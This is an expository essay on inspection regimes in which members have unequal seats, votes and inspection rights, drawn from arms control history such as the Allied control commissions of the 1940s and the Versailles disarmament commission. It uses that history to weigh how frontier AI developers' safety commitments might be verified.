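# Joint inspection regimes with unequal membership, and their use for verifying AI developers' commitments

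## What a joint inspection regime is and where inequality enters it

In a joint inspection regime, two or more parties share the work of checking whether someone has kept a commitment, by visiting sites or examining records. Most experience with these regimes comes from arms control, where states have counted each other's missiles and international officials have inspected nuclear and chemical plants. The idea has recently spread to artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models, make safety promises that outsiders cannot easily check. Some people want an international inspectorate for these companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A more modest step in the same direction is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside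 a company with access close to an employee's.

Members of these regimes seldom have equal rights and obligations. One member may have a seat but no vote, and another may inspect all the others without opening its own sites to inspection. These differences affect what inspectors find and who believes them.

### Commitment, monitoring, inspection, verification

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union made a commitment to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This was monitoring, the gathering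 of information by people or devices. Teams from each side also made short visits to the other's missile bases. Those visits were inspections, which *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines as trips of limited duration to an area, site or facility. Verification is the whole process of collecting information, analysing it and judging whether the other party has complied.

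Some commitments are not legally binding. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Inspectors can work with a commitment whether or not it is legally binding, provided it is worded precisely enough for them to know what to look for.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) splits verification into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. During analysis, analysts sort the data and try to clear up ambiguities, but some always remain. During evaluation, a government decides whether the evidence amounts to a violation, which the report describes as a more political than technical process. The government then responds during resolution, with anything from a quiet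 question to abandoning the treaty.

Joint inspection resembles three other arrangements. In self-reporting, the party that made the promise supplies all the evidence. Most regimes begin with self-reporting: each party declares what it holds and where, and inspectors then check some of these declarations on site. In a hired audit, the party under scrutiny chooses and pays an outside auditor, who then depends on that party for the next contract. European data protection law takes part of that choice away from firms. A separate body may monitor whether they follow an approved code of conduct, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *NL accreditation requirements for GDPR code of conduct monitoring bodies* (2021) restate the condition that this body must be impartial, expert and first accredited by the public regulator.

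National technical means, the third related concept, are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the phrase is also a euphemism for everything else an intelligence service can find out. A state can run these systems without signing a treaty or getting permission to enter a site, and it shares the results only if it wants to. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) says that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water relied on them alone, as did the two American–Soviet missile agreements of 1972. The negotiators never defined the term. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, complained in 1985 that they had defined far more trivial items in meticulous detail, and that neither side had pressed for a definition of this one.

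### Six roles and five inequalities

Ask who performs each part of verification, add the question of money, and six roles appear. Someone writes the rule, someone pays, someone inspects, someone opens its sites to inspection, someone judges the findings and someone enforces. Under the INF Treaty each of the two powers held all six. That symmetry is unusual, and it disappears quickly once a third party joins. Take an invented treaty that limits missiles among three countries:

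| Role | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rule | yes | yes | no |
| Pays | yes | yes | no |
| Inspects | yes | no | no |
| Opens its sites to inspection | no | yes | yes |
| Judges the findings | yes | yes | no |
| Enforces | yes | no | no |

Arden holds five of the six roles, and the one it lacks, being inspected, is the only role Corvia has. All three parties are members, so a list of signatories would not show this difference.

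Five kinds of inequality can produce a table like this one, and they do not always come together.

- Seats are unequal when only some members belong to the bodies that run the regime. Belmar sits on the commission that reads the inspectors' reports, and Corvia does not.
- Votes are unequal when members of the same body have different power over its decisions. Arden and Belmar both sit on the commission, but only Arden can block a finding of breach.
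- Inspection rights are unequal when some members may inspect others who may not inspect them. Arden sends teams to Corvia's bases, and Corvia can send none to Arden's.
- Obligations are unequal when the rule itself asks more of some members. Corvia must scrap every missile while Arden keeps a hundred.
- Technical means are unequal when some members can see for themselves and others cannot. Arden watches all three countries by satellite, and Corvia learns what Arden chooses to pass on.

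A state can belong to an inspection body and have little power in it, as some governments found on the Allied control commissions of the 1940s. Inequality of technical means is the hardest kind to spot, because a treaty can treat every member identically and still leave most of them dependent on a few. In the 1990s the United States gave the United Nations commission that was disarming Iraq satellite photographs and the use of a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, which provided information the inspectors could not have collected themselves. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that an international body that comes to rely on one or a few countries in this way may compromise its impartiality.

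The formal diplomatic norm is equality. In 1988 the United Nations Disarmament Commission agreed on sixteen principles of verification, including that all states have equal rights to take part in verifying agreements they are party to, and that verification should not discriminate. According to the handbook, nobody can apply all sixteen at once because some contradict others. Equal treatment also costs money. The IAEA spends enormous resources checking every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although only a tiny minority might ever cheat.

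Self-interest does much to keep inspections equal between two rivals, because each wants to look deep into the other's affairs and can usually get only as much access as it gives. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 American inspections in Russia and 17 Russian inspections in the United States during the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. A weak state has no such bargaining power over a strong one. *Who watches the watchers* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on work by Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi that coded 128 arms control agreements for the authority to inspect, the burden of complying and the ability to contest a finding. Authority and burden rose almost together across the agreements, and the ability to contest lagged behind both. In terms of the six roles, treaty drafters have expanded inspecting and hosting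 without giving the hosts a matching say in judging the results.

### Independence and effectiveness

One remedy for inequality among members is to make the inspectors independent. Independence is the degree to which the inspected party, or any single member, cannot choose, pay or dismiss the inspectors or edit their reports. It differs from effectiveness, which is the chance that inspectors detect and report a real breach and members act on it in time to matter. That chance is the product of the chances of success at each step, so one weak step makes the regime less effective. If inspectors catch nine breaches in ten and report them all, but members act in time on only a third of the reports, the regime is 30% effective.

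How effective verification must be depends on the stakes. UNIDIR and VERTIC's test is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act. Mayhew and colleagues use "sufficient confidence", which they call a political standard and which shifts as the consequences of cheating grow. Hiding 10% of an arsenal matters much less when the permitted total is 4,000 warheads than when it is 100.

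Verification can be strong without independent inspectors. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The three highest scores went to START I of 1991 (58.69), its successor New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). In all three, the United States and its rival inspected each other with their own employees. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA verified, came fourth at 48.82. The ranking partly reflects the scoring method, since independence was one of six components and the team weighted it below the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, automatic triggers and coverage of a weapon's life cycle. The scores also measure a treaty's provisions, not the breaches detected. Still, such treaties can work because any bias among American inspectors in Russia would have made them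 more suspicious, and Russian inspectors were checking American bases just as closely.

States outside a joint inspection regime get less assurance from it than its members do. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that when two nuclear powers inspect only each other, everyone else must take their compliance on trust. The two powers can do without independent inspectors because each sends its own, but a country that has given up nuclear weapons partly in reliance on their promises has no inspectors there.

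Iraq is the standard example of the opposite failure. IAEA inspectors worked for an international organisation, and Iraq could not dismiss them or edit their findings. Yet Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that came to light only in 1991. The agency's safeguards, its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and the secret work was elsewhere. When South Africa dismantled its weapons in the 1990s, the same agency received access "any time, anywhere" and reconstructed the past programme. The inspectors had the same employer in both countries, but in South Africa they had wider reach and a host that wanted to convince them, since it had disarmed by choice.

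### Three kinds of inspector

Inspectors come from one of three sources. Party inspectors work for one member and inspect another, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Inspectors may also work for a body that the agreement creates, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Or the parties may assign inspections to an existing body, such as the IAEA, which dates from 1957 and took on new work under the NPT from 1970.

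The best available figures on how often states have chosen each model come from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database, which a working group led by Magnus Öberg built. It covers arms control agreements since 1817 and has a separate file on mechanisms for verifying compliance. The centre first released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students analysed the data over two days, and two of the teams examined who carries out inspections. Both teams used 99 mechanisms dated 1959 to 2015, but one placed them in 31 agreements and the other in 33.

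In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements used party inspectors. Of the 38 in multilateral agreements, 53% used party inspectors, 26% a body that the treaty had established and 21% an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a practical explanation for the difference. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but a hundred members make 9,900 possible pairings of inspector and host, so a common secretariat is far simpler. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as one government's politics. The multilateral treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on observation flights (Open Skies) used party inspectors but kept the number of inspections manageable with quotas, which cap how many visits each state may make and must accept.

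A challenge inspection is one that a member demands at short notice because it believes another is cheating. Institutions ran 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms. The parties ran the other 78 themselves, and only 4 of those were challenge mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. That is plausible, but with only 13 cases, reclassifying three of the institution-run ones as party-run would erase the majority. Institution-run mechanisms are also concentrated in multilateral treaties, so the pattern may reflect the number of members more than the credibility of the inspectors.

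In the same data, all 10 clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites and sensors, and all 7 bans on concealment are in bilateral agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union could each observe the other from above and had reason to protect that ability. In a treaty with many members, most of which own no such systems, such a clause would mainly protect the few that do.

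Counts like these are a limited guide to designing a new regime. Each mechanism is a provision in an agreement, and one long protocol can contain many. START I provided for about ten types of inspection besides continuous monitoring at missile plants, so a handful of American–Soviet treaties may account for much of the bilateral total. The counts also don't measure how often states used a provision, and they have seldom invoked challenge inspections. The 99 mechanisms are a selected group, because they exist only where negotiators agreed to some checking. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found no oversight for 40% of the weapons regulated in the 128 agreements it examined.

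As *Who watches the watchers* argues, a coding scheme also cannot record who is subject to a mechanism, only that it exists, and the NPT looks almost mild by its coded mechanisms, though it puts the burden of inspection on the states without nuclear weapons. This gap matters directly for AI, where Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working from the same 99 mechanisms, think bilateral exchanges are insufficient for an international AI treaty and propose a new inspectorate. The 58 bilateral mechanisms are weak support for government oversight of a laboratory because they come from agreements between states. The most intensive of those agreements let each side inspect the other, whereas AI companies will not inspect governments.

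## A seat without equal powers: the Allied control commissions of 1943 to 1949

Italy, Romania, Finland, Bulgaria and Hungary, which had all fought alongside Germany, signed armistices with the Allies between September 1943 and January 1945. The armistices typically required them to hand over German equipment, dissolve fascist organisations and return looted property. In each country, an Allied control commission supervised compliance until a peace treaty replaced the armistice. Its officers carried out inspections, judged whether the government had complied and gave it orders. Several Allies had seats on each commission, but the Ally whose army held the country ran the commission.

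### The Italian precedent

American and British troops landed in Sicily in July 1943, and Italy surrendered in September. American and British officers staffed the Control Commission, which set up its headquarters at Brindisi beside the provisional Italian government. Stalin wanted a three-power commission with real authority. At a conference in Moscow that October, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pressed for a quick decision because the Soviet government had no representative in Italy (US State Department, 1943). The Western governments refused to create a second source of authority beside their own commander or to give Moscow a veto where only Western armies were fighting.

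They agreed instead to an Advisory Council for Italy. In a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard's *Allied Advisory Council*, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, listed its first members as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and the French Committee of National Liberation. The members could advise the Allied commander on anything except military operations and could watch the machinery of control, but could not make final decisions. They had to go through the Control Commission even to speak officially to the Italian government. In the founding directive, the council was expected to take charge of the commission eventually, but it never did.

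At the council's first meeting the Soviet member, Andrei Vyshinsky, claimed a place on the Control Commission itself, since the Italian surrender terms described it as representing the United Nations, as the Allies then called themselves. The British minister Harold Macmillan proposed making a Soviet officer a deputy chief of staff, which would give the Soviets rank without letting them interfere. The British government feared that a flat refusal would give the Soviets an excuse to exclude Western delegates from eastern European countries where the Red Army was the only Allied force. The Americans, at first reluctant, agreed, and a Soviet general took up the post early in 1944. A French general soon received a similar post, which carried no effective power over the commission's work.

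The concession failed as insurance, because Moscow copied the arrangement in Romania. Dudoi (2022) describes how Molotov gave the British and American representatives there a role "on analogy" with that of the Soviet representative in Italy. They would be a link between the commission and their governments, with access to the information they required. The Foreign Office did not think the point worth fighting. Moscow then used the analogy to limit numbers. In October 1944 the American ambassador, Harriman (1944), forwarded a Soviet reply to the British, in which Moscow argued that until recently it had had no more than five representatives on the Italian commission. The British had counted eleven, but Moscow left out those who dealt with displaced persons. It would accept "some increase" in the British mission, by agreement with the commission's Soviet president.

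Bulgaria's commission followed the same principle as those in Italy and Romania, according to *The Coordination Between the Allies and the Armistice Agreement with Bulgaria* (Dragisic, 2023). When President Truman complained at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the governments in Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary hampered Allied agents, Molotov was still pointing to Italy, replying that Soviet representatives there faced restrictions too, US State Department minutes show. He was right about command, since one army ran each country while its allies observed. But Moscow never set up an eastern European counterpart to Italy's Advisory Council, so the Western members there had only the commissions.

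### How the armistices gave the orders to Moscow

Article 18 of *The Armistice Agreement with Rumania* (1944), which Yale's Avalon Project reproduces, put the commission under the "general direction and orders" of the Soviet High Command, which was to act for all the Allies. An annex required the Romanian government to carry out all the commission's instructions. Neither provision mentions British or American members. The Western governments also agreed to let the Soviet High Command control censorship and decide how foreign embassies in Bucharest, including their own, could send letters and coded telegrams.

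Finland signed a week later on similar terms. The United States had never declared war on Finland, so Britain was the only Western member of the commission, which the Soviet politician Andrei Zhdanov led. The British officers had no American colleagues to back a protest. Moscow also let Britain send a separate political representative to Helsinki, again by analogy with Italy.

The Bulgarian terms of 28 October 1944 look more generous. Article 18 of the *Armistice Agreement with Bulgaria* (1944), transcribed on the history website WW2DB, gave the chair to a Soviet representative and provided for the "participation" of the other two powers. Until Germany's defeat, the commission would work under the general direction of the Soviet High Command, but the article did not specify who would direct it afterwards.

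The two sides interpreted the gap differently. The American ambassador in London, John Winant, put on record that in the second period the commission should follow the instructions of all three governments. The Soviet chargé d'affaires answered that the chairmanship meant Soviet direction in both periods, although the High Command's role would "be limited to a certain degree" in the second. He argued that only Soviet troops were in Bulgaria and that an equal share for all three governments would eliminate the Soviet Command from the direction of the commission. The US State Department (1945) summarised this exchange for Harriman and added that it did not intend to propose reopening the article for the moment. It had earlier told Winant to repeat that Washington wanted to re-examine the matter "at an appropriate time" (US State Department, 1944). By then the armistice was in force, and the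 United States had given up its best chance to insist on different wording.

Before the Hungarian negotiations, Harriman warned that Washington's representatives would get the same treatment in Hungary unless it registered its demands before agreeing to the armistice (quoted in an essay in the Hungarian Review). He won part of what he wanted. The *Statutes of the Allied Control Commission in Hungary* (1945, reprinted by the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales) required the chairman to inform the Western members of policy directives before issuing them and to take note of their observations. The members could ask for information, receive copies of documents, propose measures and choose the size of their delegations. They had to apply to the vice-chairman to travel in the provinces, and they could reach Hungarian officials only through the commission. They had no vote, and the section on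 their rights covered only the period up to Germany's defeat.

### What the Western members could not see or do

The Hungarian statutes did not help the missions elsewhere. The British asked for the same arrangements in Bulgaria, but Molotov dismissed the request. Barnes (1945), the American representative in Sofia, reported in February 1945 that the Russians alone made the commission's decisions and that his side normally did not hear of them, even afterward. The Western missions got fragmentary replies when they asked about specific matters. At the time, the head of the British mission was cutting his staff from about 150 to the 50 that his Soviet partner would allow.

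The fullest list of refusals comes from Romania. In July 1945 General Schuyler (1945), who led the American mission there, sent Washington seven complaints about the commission's acting head, General Susaikov. The telegram is published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Schuyler had waited three months for answers to some of his letters, including requests to bring in replacement officers and to take a boat through the Danube Delta. The three chief representatives had not met since 17 March. Susaikov would not reveal the number or location of Soviet troops in Romania, although the Romanian government was housing and feeding them. The Romanians received instructions and requisitions in the commission's name that Schuyler never saw. Susaikov had also told Schuyler that a French representative was unwelcome in Bucharest. Schuyler passed this on to Washington,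 then discovered that the man had been in the city for several days with Soviet clearance.

Two of the complaints concern money. Susaikov had ordered Romania to transfer German-held oil shares to Soviet control without consulting the Americans, and Schuyler thought this violated the armistice. On top of Romania's $300 million reparations bill, Soviet officials were also demanding the return of goods removed from Soviet territory worth 75% of that sum, or about $225 million. The historian Șandru concludes in *Comisia Aliată (Sovietică) de Control și frontierele României* that the commission systematically overstepped its powers under the armistice. The other two members could not stop this and often did not know about it in time to object.

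Still, Schuyler knew the total of the demands, although Susaikov had never told him. The missions must have learned much of what they knew by being in the country and talking to people there, and little through their rights on the commission. The Soviet government seems to have understood this. In July 1945 the Bulgarian foreign minister confirmed to Barnes that the Soviet head of the commission had forbidden the foreign ministry to correspond with foreign political representatives except through the commission.

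### The revised procedures of 1945

Just before the Potsdam conference, Moscow offered new rules for the commissions that look like a substantial change on paper. The Western missions in Hungary received theirs on 12 July, according to *Text of a Letter Transmitted on July 12*. Crane, the American general in Sofia, forwarded a similar letter for Bulgaria, and Schuyler received one for Romania on 16 July. The Hungarian version went furthest, and the three governments accepted it at Potsdam as the basis for all three commissions. *Statute of the Allied Control Commission for Hungary* contains the full text, which General Key, the American representative in Budapest, later received from the Soviet chairman, Voroshilov.

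| | Hungary, January 1945 | Romania and Bulgaria, July 1945 | Hungary, after Potsdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy directives | Chairman informs the Western members first | Chairman discusses them with the Western members first | Chairman needs the Western members' agreement |
| Meetings | When the chairman calls them | At least every ten days | At least every ten days |
| Travel | On application | Free, with notice of time and route | Free, with notice of time and route |
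| Size of missions | Each government decides | Each government decides | Each government decides, but the chairman rules on entry and exit |

The new rules did not impress the Americans in Bucharest. Melbourne (1945), in *Revised Administrative Procedure for the Allied Control Commission in Rumania*, reported that he and Schuyler agreed that virtually every difficulty they had met could have arisen under these rules too if Soviet goodwill was lacking. The Soviet side had promised regular conferences before and postponed them indefinitely whenever a discussion might be embarrassing. As Susaikov handed over the letter promising consultation, he announced, without having consulted anyone, that his side would demand all German-owned bank shares in Romania.

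Schuyler tested the promise of free travel two days later. He told Susaikov that he would inspect four Danube ports and asked for help getting coal for the boat. Schuyler reported being told that Susaikov's authority did not extend to the last two ports, Tulcea and Sulina, although the commission had representatives in both. According to another telegram from Melbourne, Soviet officials added on 24 July that the right to choose staff numbers did not cover the American political mission.

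Officials in Washington were more hopeful. The US State Department (1945) called the Romanian procedure a definite improvement, but insisted on treating it as a Soviet proposal because only the three governments together could settle the commission's organisation. Secretary of State Byrnes (1945) read the Potsdam agreement as a commitment to negotiate new statutes, but the Soviet government treated its own text as final. By February 1946 Key regarded the Hungarian statute as bogus, and the American minister in Budapest, Schoenfeld (1946), reported Key's view that even full compliance "would not materially improve American position".

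The text required Western agreement only for directives on the principal questions that the members had discussed, and the chairman called the meetings. His staff ran the divisions that dealt with the Hungarian government, and he decided who could enter the country. Key wanted a broader rule that nobody could take official action in the commission's name without all three powers.

### Germany: equal members with separate zones

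In Germany the Allies did have such a rule for joint decisions. After 1919 they had sent inspectors into a country they had left mostly unoccupied, but in 1945 they occupied all of it. Tanner argues in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992) that victors in that position need no separate arms control regime, because the enemy's state and armed forces have ceased to exist.

The *Agreement between the Allies on Control Machinery in Germany* (1944), which the European history archive CVCE reproduces, gave each commander-in-chief supreme authority in his own zone. Together, the commanders formed a Control Council for questions that affected the whole country. They took turns as chair and had to decide unanimously. France joined later, and an American *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), on the ibiblio website, refers to four members. Where the council had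 reached no agreement, the American commander was to follow his own government's instructions. A deadlock therefore did little to restrict him inside his zone, and the other commanders were in much the same position.

Each commander also disarmed the German units in his own zone. The 1944 agreement attached liaison officers from each army to the other commanders but gave no one a right to inspect another's work. In November 1945 the Soviet member, Marshal Zhukov, complained that the British were keeping German units intact. In 1946 Byrnes proposed that four-power teams check disarmament in every zone. By his account, the Soviet side would let the teams inspect the disbanding of troops but not the arms factories, where disarmament was easiest to reverse unseen.

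The council stopped working on 20 March 1948, when Zhukov's successor, Marshal Sokolovsky, walked out in protest at Western talks in London on the future of western Germany. A more modest arrangement lasted for the rest of the Cold War. In 1946 and 1947 the Soviet commander had exchanged liaison missions with each of his three Western counterparts, and each side accepted the other's mission because it wanted to send its own. Officers from the missions toured the other side's territory, apart from closed areas.

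An equal vote thus protected each member from being overruled, which the Western members in Bucharest would have valued, but it did not let any of them see into another's zone. An ally needed staff on site to do that, and the missions in eastern Europe had such staff even when they had no say in decisions.

### Was the minority seat worth having?

The United States first wanted its seats on the commissions as a source of information. In November 1944 the US State Department (1944) declined to question Soviet conduct in Romania until its own representatives had arrived in Bucharest and could report first-hand. Their detailed telegrams later reached the American delegation at Potsdam. Truman could contradict Stalin there about the movements of Allied agents partly because his own officers had been refused permission to move around.

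The missions' knowledge had gaps. A US State Department paper for Potsdam noted, for example, that Washington had no official text of the trade agreement between Moscow and Bulgaria. The missions caused some of the gaps themselves. The Hungarian Review essay quotes a British representative in Budapest who called Hungarian complaints about Soviet troops propaganda and told his staff to guard against them. It also quotes an American political adviser who reported with approval that the American members had resisted the temptation to pass on anti-Russian stories, even when they could confirm them. These officials were anxious to keep the alliance friendly, and a seat on a commission informs a government only if its representatives are willing to report what they learn.

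Schuyler made a stronger claim in June 1945, when he told the War Department he was convinced that the mere presence of the Western missions had left Romania's political and economic situation somewhat better than it would otherwise have been. He also credited timely appeals to Soviet officials with protecting some American firms. The second claim is easier to believe, since he could have watched those cases himself. He offered no evidence for the first, and he was arguing against an early peace treaty that would have closed his mission.

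A seat also allows its holder to object on the record. In late July Schuyler argued that regular consultation would oblige him to agree with or oppose each policy, and that he could no longer stay silent. He drew up objections to the seizure of industrial equipment as war booty, the upkeep of Soviet forces after the fighting ended, the return of grain and cattle consumed during the war, and the censorship of American publications. Two weeks earlier, before Potsdam, he had held back a further protest because he feared that Moscow would grant a few minor concessions and then use them to argue that the commission needed no basic change. The six-point letter that arrived soon afterwards was close to what he had feared.

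Barnes, in Sofia, made the best case against the seats. He thought that accepting consultation would make the Western members "even more effective as a tool of Russian policy", because Moscow could more plausibly present its directives as Allied. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had reached a similar view in May. In a letter quoted in the Hungarian Review, he told Harriman that the missions had not appreciably influenced events, had misled public opinion, and had made Washington share responsibility for policies it did not control. He wanted to demand full three-power treatment and to withdraw all American representatives if Moscow refused. Ferenc Nagy, who became Hungary's prime minister in 1946, later wrote that Western participation had only shielded Soviet force from world opinion.

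The Western members could have kept their seats and reduced this disadvantage. In a paper circulated at the Yalta conference in February 1945, the British government proposed that after Germany's defeat the commission in Bulgaria should use its name only when all three members agreed. If the Soviet command insisted on acting alone, it would have to act in its own name, according to the US State Department's *British Proposal Regarding the Allied Control Commission in Bulgaria*. Barnes wanted three signatures on every decision for the same reason, and Schuyler listed prior agreement to all policies among his minimum demands, in a telegram in the US State Department papers. Such a rule would have shown Romanians, Bulgarians and Hungarians which orders were the Soviet command's alone, though it would not have stopped any of them. The Hungarian statute came closest to the proposal, but it required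 agreement only for directives on principal questions and left the commission's name and seal with the chairman.

The missions achieved little beyond better rules on paper, some help for American companies and an occasional delay. In December 1945, for example, Bulgaria's foreign minister told the commission that his country could not spare the food it owed Greece. Barnes (1945) reported that the commission decided only to keep studying the matter under instructions from Moscow, Washington and London. On questions that Moscow cared about, such as oil shares, deliveries and the makeup of governments, no telegram records a Soviet official changing course because a Western member objected. In May 1946 the Romanian authorities were arresting the American missions' employees, and the US State Department (1946) could only order formal protests.

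The timing also weakened the missions. Dragisic observes that the foundations of Bulgaria's new political system were already in place when the commission began work. The missions left in 1947, when the peace treaties came into force. Those treaties limited the three countries' armed forces, but a study by Mihály Fülöp in Tanner's volume finds blatant violations as Moscow prepared for war against Yugoslavia.

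Kennan was therefore right about the missions' influence, but withdrawing them would have deprived Washington of its best source of information without making the Red Army leave. The missions were worth keeping for their reports. Their governments erred in letting a chairman they could not overrule issue orders in their name, and in leaving the terms for the second period undefined in the Bulgarian armistice when they could still have refused to sign it.

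## Inspecting some parties and exempting others

The Allies on the control commissions of the 1940s argued about their powers over one another, but none proposed letting Romanian or Hungarian officers inspect an Allied base in return. Victors can easily exempt themselves from inspection while their troops are in the defeated country. The exemption is harder to maintain in peacetime, because the inspected state regains the means to obstruct inspectors, bargain over the terms or leave the regime.

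### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned German tanks, submarines, military aircraft and chemical weapons. The victors accepted no such limits, though the preamble to the disarmament clauses presented German disarmament as a first step toward limits for all nations.

Articles 203 to 210 of the Treaty of Versailles provided for separate commissions to supervise the army, navy and air clauses. The largest was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, based in Berlin. Article 205 let its officers go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Germany paid the costs, which Tanner puts at more than 38 million gold marks by 1924. Article 206 also required Germany to attach a representative to each commission, to receive its requests and find documents for it. The German army supplied liaison officers for this work. Because they accompanied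 inspectors on visits, the army could learn where a team was going before it arrived.

France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan sent inspectors. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, French officers took the posts reserved for Americans. A French general, Charles Nollet, headed the commission. Its council decided by majority vote. France had four of the nine votes, Britain two and the others one each, so France needed only Belgium's support for a majority. The commission's French bias antagonised the British. In 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors, an Allied body that ranked above the commission, changed the rule to unanimity. This gave British officers a veto, and inspections slowed down.

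Inspectors carried out 33,381 checks in 39½ months of active work, or about 845 a month. The Germans destroyed the weapons themselves under Allied supervision. By the spring of 1922, according to newspaper figures that Tanner quotes, they had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. Nobody could say what share of Germany's total this was, because the German army had demobilised and disposed of weapons before the inspectors could count them. The treaty also did not define war material, so officers had to decide case by case whether a sporting rifle counted.

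Germany complied fastest under threat. After the Allies threatened in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, Germany met most of the terms by that autumn. At other times local officials protected paramilitary groups, and one plant in Saxony hid 600 gun barrels. The commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of what they helped it find, using money Germany had advanced for the commission's upkeep. It claimed, implausibly, to have received 20 million denunciations, about one for every three Germans.

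In January 1923 French and Belgian troops did occupy the Ruhr, but over unpaid reparations. The German government responded with passive resistance, which suspended inspections for almost two years and cost France and Belgium most of their ability to monitor German disarmament. When the inspectors returned, they made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found Germany compliant with 95% of the terms. The remaining 5% included a surviving General Staff, the training of irregular forces and arms factories that had not converted to civilian work. The Allies thought this serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland.

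The 95% figure makes the regime look more successful than it was, because some of the worst violations took place where the inspectors had no right to go. The German army worked on tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and trained pilots at Lipetsk, all in the Soviet Union. It hid much of this work from its own government. German submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. The treaty also did not cover military spending, which the French marshal Ferdinand Foch had wanted to control in 1919, and Germany invested heavily in weapons research.

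In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was importing aircraft, bombs and gas made in the Soviet Union. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission anyway. Its British member, J. H. Morgan, described the withdrawal as a concession made in return for the Locarno agreements of 1925, in which Germany had accepted its western borders.

After the commission left, Article 213 of the treaty still allowed the Council of the League of Nations to order any investigation in Germany by majority vote. France had fought for majority voting in 1919 so that no single government could block an investigation. The Council never ordered one, even when Germany began to rearm openly in the 1930s. A few Allied military experts stayed until 1930, but they had no right to inspect.

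### West Germany among its allies

By 1954 the Western governments wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but France wanted protection against those soldiers. Seven countries therefore founded the Western European Union (WEU): Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Its Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris, had authority over every member. According to Raflik's *Arms control*, covering every member was meant to let France monitor German rearmament without singling Germany out.

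The obligations were still unequal. West Germany promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also renounced long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons, with a few exceptions. The other six members made no such promises. The agency checked West Germany's compliance and compared every member's stocks of major weapons on the European mainland with agreed levels.

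Britain had negotiated the words "on the mainland", which meant the agency could not inspect British territory or British forces outside mainland Europe. In return, Britain undertook to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent, but in 1957 it decided to reduce these forces. The agency also had no right to inspect forces under NATO command by itself, so Britain argued that its mainland depots were NATO facilities. NATO officials formally led such inspections, with agency staff accompanying them, according to Dankward Gerhold's chapter in Tanner's volume.

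The agency relied mostly on documents. Each year it sent every government a questionnaire, compared the answers with budgets and NATO data, and then sent teams of three to check some of the figures on site, normally with at least five working days' notice. Between 1968 and 1973 it averaged 70 inspections a year across all seven countries. The commission of the 1920s had carried out 70 in three days, but it was disarming a recent enemy rather than checking figures supplied by allies.

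France escaped control of its nuclear weapons without any formal exemption. Under Protocol III of the WEU treaty, the Council would cap a member's nuclear stocks on the mainland once that member had passed the experimental stage and started "effective production". Anthony Eden assured the House of Commons that the agency could adequately control atomic weapons held by any member (Hansard, 1954). France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Two years later another British minister, Edward Heath, said that no controls applied yet, because production had not begun and the Council had accepted French assurances on this (Hansard, 1962). That November he explained that governments themselves notified the WEU and that controls followed (Hansard, 1962). He later added that the agency considered every government's figures for 1962 satisfactory (Hansard, 1963).

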